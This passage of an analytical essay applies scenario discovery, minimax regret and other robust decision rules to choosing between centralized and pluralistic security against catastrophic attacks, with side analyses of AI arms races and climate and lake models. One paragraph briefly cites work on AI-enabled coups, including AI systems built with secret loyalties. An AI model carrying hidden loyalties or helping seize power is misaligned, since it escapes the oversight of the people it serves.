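An analyst might reasonably stop after the third cut. The resulting box shows that pluralism tends to be the wrong choice if at least 100,000 actors could destroy civilization and defenses stop no more than 99% of attacks. Pluralism is the wrong choice in 23 of the 27 futures in the box. It is also the wrong choice in seven futures outside the box, including two in which defenses stop 99.9% of attacks but ten million actors could destroy civilization.

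The exact condition derived above would have captured all 30 futures and no others. PRIM can't find it because the condition depends on the number of actors multiplied by the share of attacks that get through. More actors can offset better defenses, so the boundary between success and failure runs diagonally, and a box with sides parallel to the axes can only approximate it. Kwakkel's software includes a version of PRIM that rotates the axes first, which can help with boundaries like this.

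The box also has no limit on the capture rate, although the capture rate makes up half of the exact condition. At the fourth cut, dropping the highest capture rate would have raised the density by the same amount as dropping the 99% defenses, so the choice between them was arbitrary. Capture still matters, since three of the four futures that the three-cut box wrongly includes have the highest capture rate, but anyone who saw only the finished box might miss this.

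In larger problems, a high density can require limits on many inputs. A worked example in EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* has 882 cases, 89 of them of interest. The first box captures 45 cases, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But the box restricts six inputs, and a rule with six conditions is hard to remember and even harder to debate in a parliament.

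### What the model leaves out

Like the earlier arithmetic for star systems, the formula for pluralism treats the actors as independent. If the million actors in the dangerous future acted in blocs of 1,000, there would be only 1,000 independent decisions. A bloc that attacked would almost certainly get through defenses that stop half of all attempts, but the yearly hazard would be 0.001 and the chance of surviving the century 0.905. The risk of capture alone limits that chance to at most 0.819 under centralized security, so correlation on this scale would reverse the choice in favor of pluralism.

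Deterrence would lower *p*, but for pluralism to match centralized security in the same future, again assuming independent actors, it would have to prevent 99.6% of attacks. If more than about one attack in 250 came from people who don't mind dying, threats alone couldn't prevent enough of them.

The model also treats the first successful attack as the end of civilization. If civilization could recover from nine in ten such attacks, the pluralistic hazard would fall to a tenth of its value. With a million actors and weak defenses, the chance of surviving the century would still be under 1%. Recovery from capture could matter more. In the milder future, with 10,000 actors, recovering from half of all captures would halve the capture rate and make the two arrangements almost exactly equal. Caplan's and Buterin's arguments are reasons to doubt that people could overthrow a captured authority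 that often.

Analysts don't have to settle these questions before they run a simulation. Kwakkel recommends treating a disputed relationship as another uncertain input, with a value for each version of the relationship. For example, one value could represent independent attackers and another could represent blocs. Scenario discovery would then show whether the dispute affects the choice. It wouldn't in the milder future, because pluralism already performs better there and blocs would only increase its advantage.

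### Switching when the danger grows

Lempert and colleagues made their strategy more robust by letting it adapt. A civilization could try the same by staying pluralistic while few actors have destructive weapons and centralizing when the number approaches the threshold.

Suppose defenses always stop 90% of attacks, and there are 10,000 capable actors for the first half of a century and a million for the second half. The authority would miss one attack in a thousand, as before. Staying pluralistic throughout gives a 0.6% chance of surviving the century, and centralizing from the start gives 81%. Switching exactly at mid-century gives 86%, because it avoids 50 years of exposure to capture.

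This gain is small, and delaying the switch by about six months is enough to cancel the advantage over centralizing from the start. If the switch comes ten years late, the chance of survival falls to 32%. Nobody could set up a world authority in six months, so the powers would have to begin long before they knew whether the extra attackers would appear.

They might also fail to agree. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups must contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe in a game modeled on climate change. Contributions collapse when the players don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. The number of actors at which pluralism becomes too dangerous is at least as uncertain as a climate threshold.

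A civilization could instead centralize first and return to pluralism if defenses improved. That avoids the deadly delay, but it requires the authority to give up power on schedule, which the authorities people have to worry about would be unwilling to do.

Adaptation works better in Wonderland than in security because a late correction in Wonderland usually results in some lost growth or environmental damage. In the security case, with a million actors and defenses that stop 90% of attacks, each year of delay carries nearly a 10% chance of destruction. An adaptive security strategy would need very early warning, or a partial arrangement already in place that the powers could expand quickly.

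### The remaining bet

Once nobody can improve the strategies, the last step is to determine what someone would have to believe to prefer each one. The milder future has 10,000 actors and defenses that stop 90% of attacks, while the dangerous one has a million actors and defenses that stop half. If the authority misses one attack in a thousand, centralizing gives the higher overall chance of survival whenever the dangerous future has a probability above about 10%.

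If the authority misses one attack in ten, the break-even probability jumps to 94%, because the authority would save almost no one in the dangerous future but still bring the risk of capture in the milder one. So although *r* barely affects which arrangement is safer in a given future, it greatly affects the break-even probability.

Survival is also only one measure. Suppose people regard a future under a central authority, even one that nobody captures, as worth half as much as a future among independent powers. The break-even probability for the competent authority, which misses one attack in a thousand, then rises from 10% to 56%. Slight Speed-Up looked robust until the researchers changed the measure, and the same could happen to centralized security. Analysts using RDM would normally report survival and quality of life separately, since the parties won't agree on how to combine them.

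These figures suggest that how often the authority would miss an attack is worth studying as well as the mature balance. Two people who both give the dangerous future a 50% chance should still make opposite choices if one expects the authority to miss one attack in a thousand and the other expects it to miss one in ten. Evidence about how well inspectors find hidden laboratories would bear directly on that disagreement, and people can gather some of it now.

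### Proposals to use the method for AI

For AI governance, Max Reddel's series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* recommends an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which many actors follow their own rules and respond to one another. For existential risk from AI, the actors would include developers, regulators, international bodies, the public and perhaps the AI systems themselves. The uncertainties would include how fast AI capabilities grow and how many secret laboratories exist. The levers include audits, licenses, and chips that occasionally save a copy of the AI model running on them.

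A search algorithm would then look for combinations of levers that can't be improved on one measure without doing worse on another. Researchers would test those combinations in tens of thousands of scenarios and keep the ones that do acceptably in most. Reddel describes the examples as rough and preliminary, and they cover only the model's design.

Mengesha was still making the case for RDM in 2026. The paper argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and are poorly prepared for its failure. It proposes a registry where AI laboratories, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans for specified emergencies. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. The registry could supply some of the information that a simulation needs, such as how quickly each party would respond, but it isn't a simulation.

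Both proposals would need additions before anyone could use them to choose between centralized and pluralistic security. Reddel's list of uncertainties covers the growth of the danger fairly well, and one of its entries, the number of secret laboratories, is close to *N* in the small model. But the list omits the chance that somebody captures the regulator. An analysis with that omission would set *c* to zero, and the condition derived above would then favor centralization in every future where attacks sometimes succeed and the authority stops at least some of them.

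## How the list of scenarios changes the answer

The payoff table used for maximin and minimax regret accounts for capture only by lowering the scores of centralized security and, to a lesser extent, the intermediate arrangement. Giving capture its own columns changes which arrangement the rules select.

### Capture as a separate state

Centralized security's score of 45 in the defense-dominant world averages outcomes under decent governments and permanent tyrannies. We can separate them by splitting each world into one where a central authority would stay benign and one where it would fall to a ruler who misuses it.

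| Arrangement | Offense dominates, authority benign | Offense dominates, authority captured | Defense dominates, authority benign | Defense dominates, authority captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized security | 80 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Pluralistic security | 10 | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Intermediate arrangement | 45 | 25 | 75 | 55 |

The "captured" columns describe worlds in which somebody would capture a central authority if one existed. Pluralistic security has no such authority, so it scores the same in both versions of each world. The intermediate arrangement loses only 20 points when its shared body is captured, because that body controls only a few technologies.

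If only the two pure options are available, maximin and minimax regret now both pick pluralistic security, whereas both chose centralized security on the two-column table. Pluralistic security scores 10 at worst, while centralized security scores 0. Its largest regret is 70, in the offense-dominant world with a benign authority, compared with 85 for centralized security, in the defense-dominant world with a captured authority. If the intermediate arrangement is also available, both rules pick it, with a worst score of 25 and a largest regret of 35.

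The two tables are consistent if the chance of capture is one in four. Centralized security then averages 0.75 × 80 = 60 in the offense-dominant world and 0.75 × 60 = 45 in the other, while the intermediate arrangement averages 40 and 70. These are the scores in the two-column table, so that table already included a probability of capture, even though people use maximin and minimax regret to avoid relying on probabilities.

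A different chance of capture would have given different scores:

| Chance of capture | Centralized security's scores | Its largest regret | Pluralistic security's largest regret | Break-even probability of offense dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 and 60 | 25 | 70 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 76 and 57 | 28 | 66 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 60 and 45 | 40 | 50 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 40 and 30 | 55 | 30 | 0.65 |

Between the pure options, minimax regret on the two-column table switches to pluralistic security once the chance of capture exceeds about 32%.

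Nobody has a reliable figure for that chance. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of a lasting world tyranny much lower than Caplan's 5%, but neither figure assumes that a world government exists. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. One route is to replace soldiers with AI, which also worries Buterin, and another is for the head of an AI project to build systems with secret loyalties. A central authority would probably depend on AI systems for surveillance and weapons.

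The four-column table lets people choose without agreeing on the chance of capture, but it ignores that chance even when they do agree. If everyone put it at 1%, the answers would not change. The answers depend on how bad capture would be. If life under a captured authority were worth more than 15 points instead of 0, both rules would again rank centralized security above pluralistic security.

Splitting only one option's risks is also unfair to that option. Pluralistic security's 10 is an average too, and could combine a one-in-eight chance that the powers restrain one another and reach 80 with a seven-in-eight chance that somebody destroys everything. If we split the offense-dominant columns that way as well, both pure options score 0 at worst, and maximin can't choose between them. Minimax regret still picks pluralistic security, but its maximum regret rises from 70 to 80, compared with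 85 for centralized security.

Analysts could keep splitting scenarios until every column described a single outcome. Nearly every arrangement would then score 0 in some column, and maximin would be useless. Analysts need a reason for stopping at a particular point, and whatever point they choose, they should divide each option's main risks equally finely.

### More than one balance

The tables also use a single offense-defense balance for the whole world, although the balance depends on who is attacking whom. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), by the political scientists Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, gives examples from European wars. The English Channel made attacks between France and Britain harder than attacks between France and Germany. Napoleon's armies moved fast through central Europe because they could live off its rich farmland, but in poorer Russia they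 needed long supply columns, which slowed them down.

The attacker's aim matters too. A state might find it very expensive to occupy its neighbor and very cheap to kill the neighbor's population with a pathogen.

Even between the same two powers there are two balances, one for each direction of attack. Imagine a planet and its fortified moon. An attack on the moon costs the planet $2 for every $1 the moon needs to prevent it. The moon can drop rocks on the planet, so an attack in that direction costs $1 for every $6 the planet needs to prevent it. Multiplying the two ratios gives the *compound balance*:

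2/1 × 1/6 = 1/3

A compound balance below 1 favors attack for both sides. For each dollar the moon spends, the planet must spend $2 to attack or $6 to defend. For each dollar the planet spends, the moon must spend about 17 cents to attack or 50 cents to defend. Attacking costs each side a third as much as defending, so each has a reason to strike first, even though the moon is easy to defend. If the planet could cut its cost of defense below $2, the compound balance would rise above 1 and both sides would do better to defend.

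Improving one power's defenses can make another power less safe. A state that secretly vaccinated its people against a pathogen could release it with less fear of killing its own population.

No agreed method exists for combining these balances into one, and a simple average can badly mislead. Suppose that in nine of ten conflicts an attack costs ten times as much as preventing it, while in the tenth it costs a thousandth as much. The geometric mean of the ten ratios is about 4, which suggests a defense-dominant world. But if the tenth conflict involves a weapon that can kill everyone, the other nine hardly matter.

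If pathogens, software and weapons in space can each favor either attack or defense, a table could instead have eight columns, one for each combination. If an advantage for attackers in any one domain is enough to destroy civilization, as in Otto and SammyDMartin's single domain theorem, pluralistic security is in danger in seven of the eight. Someone who gave the columns equal probabilities would therefore put the chance of that danger at 7/8 instead of 1/2. That figure is too high if some of the domains can't produce a weapon that ends civilization, and anyone can change it by adding or merging domains.

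### When neither side has the advantage

The satisficing calculations assumed that each arrangement's value changes linearly as the balance moves from defense to offense. Bressler and colleagues argue that the relationship is U-shaped for independent states, which do best when defense has a strong advantage, second best when offense does, and worst in between.

Their model has two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. When defense is strong, a small army deters attack and both states can spend their resources on other things. As offense gets stronger, keeping the peace takes more and more arms. At some point peace breaks down, and from there a further shift toward offense helps in two ways:

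- Extra arms improve a state's chance of winning most when the balance is neutral. When offense is very strong, striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states commit less to the war.
- Wars end sooner, because attacks succeed instead of turning into stalemates.

The winner then absorbs the loser and needs no more arms. Japan was divided among warlords for more than a century while technology and military organization made it hard to conquer and hold territory. Better siege methods and professional armies made conquest feasible, and unification led to the peaceful Edo period, which lasted until 1868. In China, the first emperor conquered the rival kingdoms in nine years after new siege engines made their fortifications vulnerable.

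The improvement at the offensive end thus comes largely from conquest. Independent powers do tolerably well there in the model because war soon brings them under a central authority. In the payoff table, part of pluralistic security's score in an offense-dominant world would therefore reflect outcomes under that authority.

The argument also requires that wars be cheap enough for someone to gain by winning. In the model, a state refuses to attack even if victory is certain when:

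yearly cost of the war > (disputed issues)/2 + β × (enemy territory + arms spending)

Here β is the weight a state puts on next year compared with this one, and each state's yearly resources count as 1. If the disputed issues are worth 0.4, the enemy's territory is worth 0.5, arms spending is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the right side is 0.74. A victory that permanently reduced the winner's yearly resources by more than 74% wouldn't be worth having. Bressler and colleagues think that nuclear weapons may already have put much of the world in this position.

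Mature weapons could easily be even more destructive, and then a strong advantage for attackers might bring peace between states that value their survival, rather than short wars that do little damage. But the model doesn't include anyone who wants to destroy civilization whatever the consequences, so it can't show that pluralism would be safe.

The three authors also say that their analysis doesn't justify conquering the whole world. Oceans and mountains favor defenders, and a bad regime becomes more entrenched as it controls more territory. Leaders have also often overestimated offense. Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 expected quick victories but fought wars of attrition that lasted years. Their model supports uniting areas that are easy to attack from within and hard to attack from outside, such as islands. On a larger scale, that could mean one authority per solar system and independence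 between distant systems.

A bad middle can change which arrangement a decision rule selects. Suppose pluralistic security's value falls in a straight line from 85 in the defense-dominant world to 5 at a neutral balance, then rises to 10 in the offense-dominant world. It now meets a threshold of 65 in only 12.5% of the range instead of 27%. The intermediate arrangement still meets it in 17%, so it now wins. A table with only the two extreme worlds would be the same with or without the dip in the middle.

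### When the choice changes the balance

Maximin and minimax regret assume that the choice can't affect the true state of the world. That would be wrong if independent powers invested heavily in defense and a central authority didn't, which is roughly what Buterin's case for defensive technology gives reason to hope.

Suppose the probability of an offense-dominant world is 0.6, but the investment made under pluralistic security would lower it to 0.3. The expected score of pluralistic security rises from 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 85 = 40 to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 85 = 62.5. Centralized security stays at 54, so pluralistic security goes from 14 points behind to 8.5 points ahead. Lowering the probability to about 0.41 would be enough to tie. Yet the regret table doesn't change, and minimax regret still selects centralized security, whose maximum regret is 40, compared with 50 for pluralistic security.

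One can try to repair the table by describing the states so that no choice affects them, as with the authority that somebody would capture if it existed:

| Arrangement | Offense wins regardless | Defense wins regardless | Defense wins only if independent powers invest in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized security | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Pluralistic security | 10 | 85 | 85 |

With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, this table gives the same expected scores, 54 for centralized security and 62.5 for pluralistic security. The largest regrets are also still 40 and 50, because the new column gives centralized security a regret of only 25. The minimax-regret choice would change only if people could rule out the first column altogether, since pluralistic security is better in both of the others. Defensive investment that makes a bad outcome less likely without ruling it out does not affect the choice,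 however effective it is.

It is uncertain whether pluralism would have this effect. Early investment can't create a defense against an unstoppable weapon, but the offense-defense balance once technology matures also depends on where people live, how they organize their defenses and how much both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment favors attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high.

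For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a fraction *x* of them. Attackers can use the flaws they find and defenders miss, an average of 100 × *x*(1 − *x*). As both sides go from finding 10% to 50%, this number rises from 9 to 25. If both find 99%, it falls to about 1.

That result assumes defenders keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that "leading-edge" technology firms can generally be expected to invest in defense, but trailing-edge organizations may not, in which case more investment by attackers gives attackers the advantage. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and a poorly funded defender finds 10%, 81% remain usable. Under pluralistic security, some powers would probably be poor or careless, and a pathogen that escaped from one of them could threaten all the others.

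Defensive spending can also make attacks more productive. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which both sides use AI, and calculates the ratio of the effect of one more unit of offensive investment to that of one more unit of defensive investment. A ratio below 1 means defense does more per unit. Part of the attacker's return comes from eroding the defender's AI defenses, and this part grows as the defender builds more of them. A defender who starts with a ratio below 1 can therefore lose that advantage by investing. The defender may still end up safer overall, because the ratio describes only the next unit on each side.

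The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defense may speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance unpredictably. It cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If the investment in the example raised the probability of offense dominance from 0.6 to 0.7, pluralistic security's expected score would fall to 32.5.

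Military history gives some support to the hope that defenders adapt. Bressler and colleagues recall that after siege cannon made medieval walls obsolete, Italian architects designed fortresses that could withstand cannon fire. But offense adapted as well. Attacks on the Western Front failed throughout 1915, but by 1918 new tactics and tanks had made them much more effective. Defenders also have to survive long enough to learn, which would be impossible against a weapon that killed everybody. The Soviet Union lost some four million soldiers in the second half of 1941, including prisoners, but had the space to recover and improve its methods. France fell in 1940 before it could adapt.

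Centralization could also create people who want to destroy civilization. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating Bostrom's apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of it, and that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalize more people, even if the authorities mean well. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution.

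A novel is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but the small model from robust decision making shows when it would matter. Suppose that in the dangerous future, with a million capable actors and defenses that stop half of all attacks, centralization makes people ten times as likely to attempt one. If the authority misses one attack in a thousand, the chance of surviving a century falls from 78% to 50%, still far better than under pluralism. If it misses one in ten, the tenfold rise in attempts offsets all the attacks it prevents, and the risk of capture makes centralization the worse choice.

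Ćirković also proposes reducing the uncertainty by mapping the space of possible technologies, so that people could locate the dangerous ones before anyone developed them. He compares the map to a mechanic's mental picture of a car, which doesn't have to include every part to be useful for finding a fault. Even an incomplete map might eliminate some columns from the table. Its makers would have to be careful about publishing it, since it would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

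### Rivals who respond

A powerful state that saw a rival about to become the world's central authority might well try to stop it. Decision rules designed for uncertainty about nature, where no one is trying to block an option, can then lead everyone to a bad result.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. The first to build it receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by the same amount, because the resulting AI is more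 dangerous.

Accelerating against a rival that doesn't is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), minus the shared cost. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the first part is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The expected payoffs at two levels of shared cost are:

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 54 for that country, 6 for the other |
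| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

At a shared cost of 10, which is less than 24, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. At a shared cost of 30, they are in a *coordination game*. Neither gains by accelerating if the other doesn't, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same.

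In the coordination game, each country can treat the other's choice as an unknown state of nature. The baseline pace then scores 6 at worst and acceleration scores 30, so maximin selects acceleration. The largest regret is 24 for the baseline pace and 6 for acceleration, so minimax regret also selects acceleration. If both countries follow either rule, each gets 30. If both had kept the baseline pace, each would have gotten 60 and neither would have wanted to deviate. Minimax regret selects the baseline pace only if the shared cost is above 48. Maximin never does, because a country whose rival accelerates bears the shared cost whether or not it accelerates too.

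Promises, inspections and threats can change what a rival does, but the rules don't account for them. Abraham and colleagues emphasize inspections because a country will hold back only if it can tell that the other is doing so. They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until one of them succeeds. Restraint is stable in this version if the countries benefit enough from it in the meantime. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if there is a 90% chance each round that nobody succeeds, a country must get at least about 1.6 points more per round from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must get 14 more.

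In the model, both countries have the same payoffs and information, neither can attack the other, and no other countries or companies are included. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a separate RAND paper, models the United States and China choosing between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant choice for both. Adding "wonder weapons" from an AI breakthrough, preemptive strikes, or repeated play makes the situation less stable, although repeated play can support restraint in the earlier model. Root finds that shared risks, such as losing control of the AI or its spread to others, could still give both countries a reason to cooperate on preventing its spread.

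The payoff table leaves out the risk of trying to establish a central authority. Let *w* be the chance that the attempt starts a war that destroys everything of value. Centralized security's scores become 60(1 − *w*) and 45(1 − *w*), and the minimax-regret choice between the two pure options switches to pluralism once *w* exceeds about 9.5%. An attempt to disarm several nuclear powers against their will could easily carry a larger risk.

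How the authority comes to power therefore affects the choice, so each route should have its own row. If founding it by agreement carried a 2% risk of such a war, its largest regret would be about 41, compared with about 49 for pluralistic security. If founding it by force carried a 30% risk, the figures would be 53.5 and 32. Bressler and colleagues likewise consider federation better than conquest. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. This might keep the risk lower while rivals negotiate. But one power can't choose the agreed route alone. If the others refuse, its options are force and continued pluralism, and with these numbers minimax regret favors pluralism.

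## How the rules have compared on other problems

Researchers have compared several decision rules on problems involving polluted lakes, climate policy, water supply and an endangered species. Most of these comparisons use models, so they show what each rule would choose and how that choice scores in the model, but not how well the rule works in practice.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

The closest analogue to the security choice is a small town deciding how much to pollute its lake. In the model of Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, development brings both income and phosphorus. Above some concentration of phosphorus the water suddenly turns cloudy, perhaps for good, and nobody knows what that concentration is. Lempert and Collins compared maximizing expected utility, the precautionary principle and three approaches to robustness:

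- giving up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions
- doing well enough over a wide range of futures
- keeping options open

In ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise that rebuilds the model, the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus each year and receives about 0.1 units from nature and *L* units from the town. A clear lake therefore settles at a concentration of (0.1 + *L*)/0.8. A cloudy lake also recycles 0.25 units a year, so it settles at (0.35 + *L*)/0.8. Even if the town stopped polluting, a cloudy lake would stay at about 0.44. If the threshold is lower than that, the town can't make the water clear again.

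Evidence from nearby lakes puts the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely around 0.8. The expected-value strategy relies entirely on this estimate. It starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year and raises that amount by up to 0.027 each year, with a modest safety margin. The lab compares it with the original study's most cautious strategy, using settings read off a chart. That strategy starts at 0.01 units a year, raises the amount by at most 0.01 each year, and keeps about twice the safety margin.

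The lab's simulations reproduce the main behavior of the original model, though not all its results. They give these total utilities over a century, with later years discounted:

| Strategy | True threshold 0.3 | True threshold 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value | −310.8 | 15.2 | 293.4 |
| Cautious | −17.4 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

The expected-value strategy starts with a level of pollution that moves the lake toward a concentration of 0.51. If the threshold is 0.3, the town finds out only after the water has turned cloudy, and cuts its pollution too late.

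Maximin and minimax regret both select the cautious strategy. The satisficing rule does too if the town accepts a regret of up to 12. The cautious strategy stays within that limit at every threshold the lab tried, while the expected-value strategy exceeds it when the threshold is below 0.6.

The approach that trades performance for less dependence on assumptions puts a weight *z* on a strategy's regret if the scientific estimate is right and 1 − *z* on its regret in the worst case. The two strategies tie when:

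8.0*z* = 293.4(1 − *z*), so *z* ≈ 0.97

The town would therefore have to put the odds that the estimate is right at about 37 to 1 before it chose the expected-value strategy. Setting *z* = 0 gives the strictest form of precaution, in which only the worst case counts.

*The Lake Problem*, a guide to the literature, describes a 2003 study with a similar lesson. Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed that people who maximize expected utility can make a lake's ecosystem collapse periodically if they are uncertain about its threshold. But in the town's case, the problem is more the probabilities than the rule. If the town thought there was even a 3% chance that the threshold was 0.3, and otherwise expected 0.9, maximizing expected utility would also lead it to choose the cautious strategy.

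*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choice only in special cases. They do so in the lake problem because the loss from polluting too much is 37 times the loss from polluting too little. In the security table, the losses from the two mistakes are much closer, at 50 and 40 points, so small changes in the scores or the available options can lead to different choices under the two rules.

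Lempert and Collins found that their three robust approaches led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. The uncertainty in the security choice is easily deep enough, but three arrangements are hardly a rich set of options.

The lake problem shows why the second condition matters. With only two strategies available, a town that gave the estimate odds of 20 to 1 would have to choose the cautious one, and would lose half the possible benefit if the estimate was right. A strategy between the two might lose much less. Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested three ways of searching for strategies on three versions of the lake problem. The methods that put more emphasis on robustness during the search found more robust strategies.

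### A hundred climate models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of the damage from warming. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each model, tested all 100 paths in all 100 models, and selected the path with the smallest maximum regret.

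The selected path reaches zero emissions in 2050 and soon afterwards removes more carbon dioxide than people emit. About 80% of the candidate paths reach zero only after 2050, and 30% only after 2100. Peak warming under the selected path averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, while some combinations of path and model reach 5°C.

As in the lake problem, the two kinds of mistake cause unequal regret. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets arise in models where warming does lasting harm to economic growth.

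The researchers also gave every model the same probability and calculated the path with the highest expected welfare. That path reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the regret-based path. They conclude that using regret instead of expected value requires faster emissions cuts.

Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. They also selected the path with the smallest *average* regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. But minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing the average score:

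average regret = (average of the best scores) − (average score of the policy)

The average of the best scores is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest average score has the lowest average regret. In the security table, the best scores average 72.5. The intermediate arrangement has the highest average score, 55, and therefore the lowest average regret, 17.5.

The path with the smallest average regret is thus the equal-probability choice among the 100 candidates. The slower path is also an equal-probability choice, but it could take any feasible shape, whereas each candidate was the best path for one particular model. Because the rule is the same, the gap of nearly thirty years between the two paths must come from the different sets of options or from details of the computation. When minimax regret and equal probabilities are both applied to the 100 candidates, the selected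 paths are nearly identical until 2050. After that, the paths differ mainly in how soon carbon removal exceeds emissions.

A list of security arrangements that are each ideal for one world leaves out compromises. If one rule can choose a compromise and another can't, we learn little about the rules by comparing their results.

The list of models may also be lopsided, since it includes five models of damage but only two of the cost of cutting emissions, both adapted from the same earlier model. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that few suitable cost models exist. If costs could turn out much higher than either cost model assumes, cutting too fast would cause more regret, and the minimax-regret path might cut emissions more slowly. A security study would have the same problem if it described a dozen kinds of attack in detail but represented capture with a single fixed rate.

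### When the policy might not work

Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, reaches general results with a much simpler model. Cutting emissions costs *C*, and severe climate change causes a loss of *L*. The cuts may also fail to prevent the loss. The total costs are:

| Choice | Cuts needed and effective | Cuts unnecessary | Cuts needed but ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
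| Cut emissions | *C* | *C* | *C* + *L* |
| Don't cut | *L* | 0 | *L* |

The worst possible cost is *C* + *L* with emissions cuts and *L* without them. Maximin therefore rejects the cuts if there is any chance that they won't work, however large the loss. If the cuts are certain to work, it favors them whenever *C* is less than *L*.

Minimax regret gives a more sensible answer. The largest regret from cutting is *C*, the wasted cost, and the largest regret from not cutting is *L* − *C*. The rule therefore favors cutting if *L* is more than twice *C*, whether or not the cuts could fail. Maximizing expected value favors cutting if *C* is less than *pL*, where *p* is the chance that the cuts are both needed and effective. The two conditions are the same at *p* = 1/2, so minimax regret again leads to the same choice as maximizing expected value with an even chance.

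The same thing happens to maximin in the security choice. Suppose the original payoff table gains a third world in which offense dominates and a central authority can't stop the weapons. Pluralistic security still scores 10 in this world, but centralized security scores 5, because its people lose their independence and get no protection in return. Between the two pure options, maximin switches from centralized to pluralistic security, whose worst score is now higher. Minimax regret still selects centralized security, because its largest regret is still 40, compared with 50 for pluralistic security.

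Someone who uses maximin to argue for a world authority therefore has to rule out this third world completely. Excluding it as too unlikely requires a judgment about probability. Clarke accepts that neither rule is entirely free of probabilities, since somebody has to decide which states are plausible enough to include.

Clarke also considers using geoengineering as a backup if the cuts fail. Suppose it costs *G*, including any damage it does. The worst cost with cuts then becomes *C* + *G*, and maximin favors cutting if this is less than *L*. But this holds only if people can't use the backup without cutting emissions first. If they could, their worst cost without cuts would be *G*, and maximin would again reject the cuts. Refuges that helped survivors rebuild would raise the same issue in the security choice, because independent powers could build them too.

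### Whether robustness measures agree

Water planners have compared more of these rules than anyone else. McPhail and colleagues explain the differences by breaking every robustness measure into three steps. The first leaves the scores as they are, converts them to regrets, or marks them as passing or failing. The second selects which scenarios to use, such as the worst one or all of them. The third combines the results into one number.

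A difference in any of the three steps can make two measures give different results. For example, maximin and minimax regret differ only in the first step, while maximin and equal probabilities differ in the other two.

McPhail and colleagues review several earlier comparisons:

- The 2015 study of urban water supply in North Carolina, by Herman and colleagues, compared two measures based on regret with two based on thresholds. The choice of measure could significantly change which plan came out best, but the two regret measures tended to agree.
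- Roach and colleagues (2016) compared info-gap theory with Starr's domain criterion. Both ask whether an option is good enough, yet the choice between them could greatly affect the trade-offs that planners faced.
- Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) compared maximin, its optimistic opposite, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret and equal probabilities. They found that a measure that doesn't match the decision maker's preferences can make a system seem to perform worse than it does.

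McPhail and colleagues ran their own tests on three cases: new water supplies for Adelaide, the management of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary river modeled on part of the Rhine. The results supported their account of when measures disagree. The problem also arises in energy planning. *How robust is a robust policy?* used five measures to design policies for Europe's energy transition and found that the measures emphasized different aspects of robustness.

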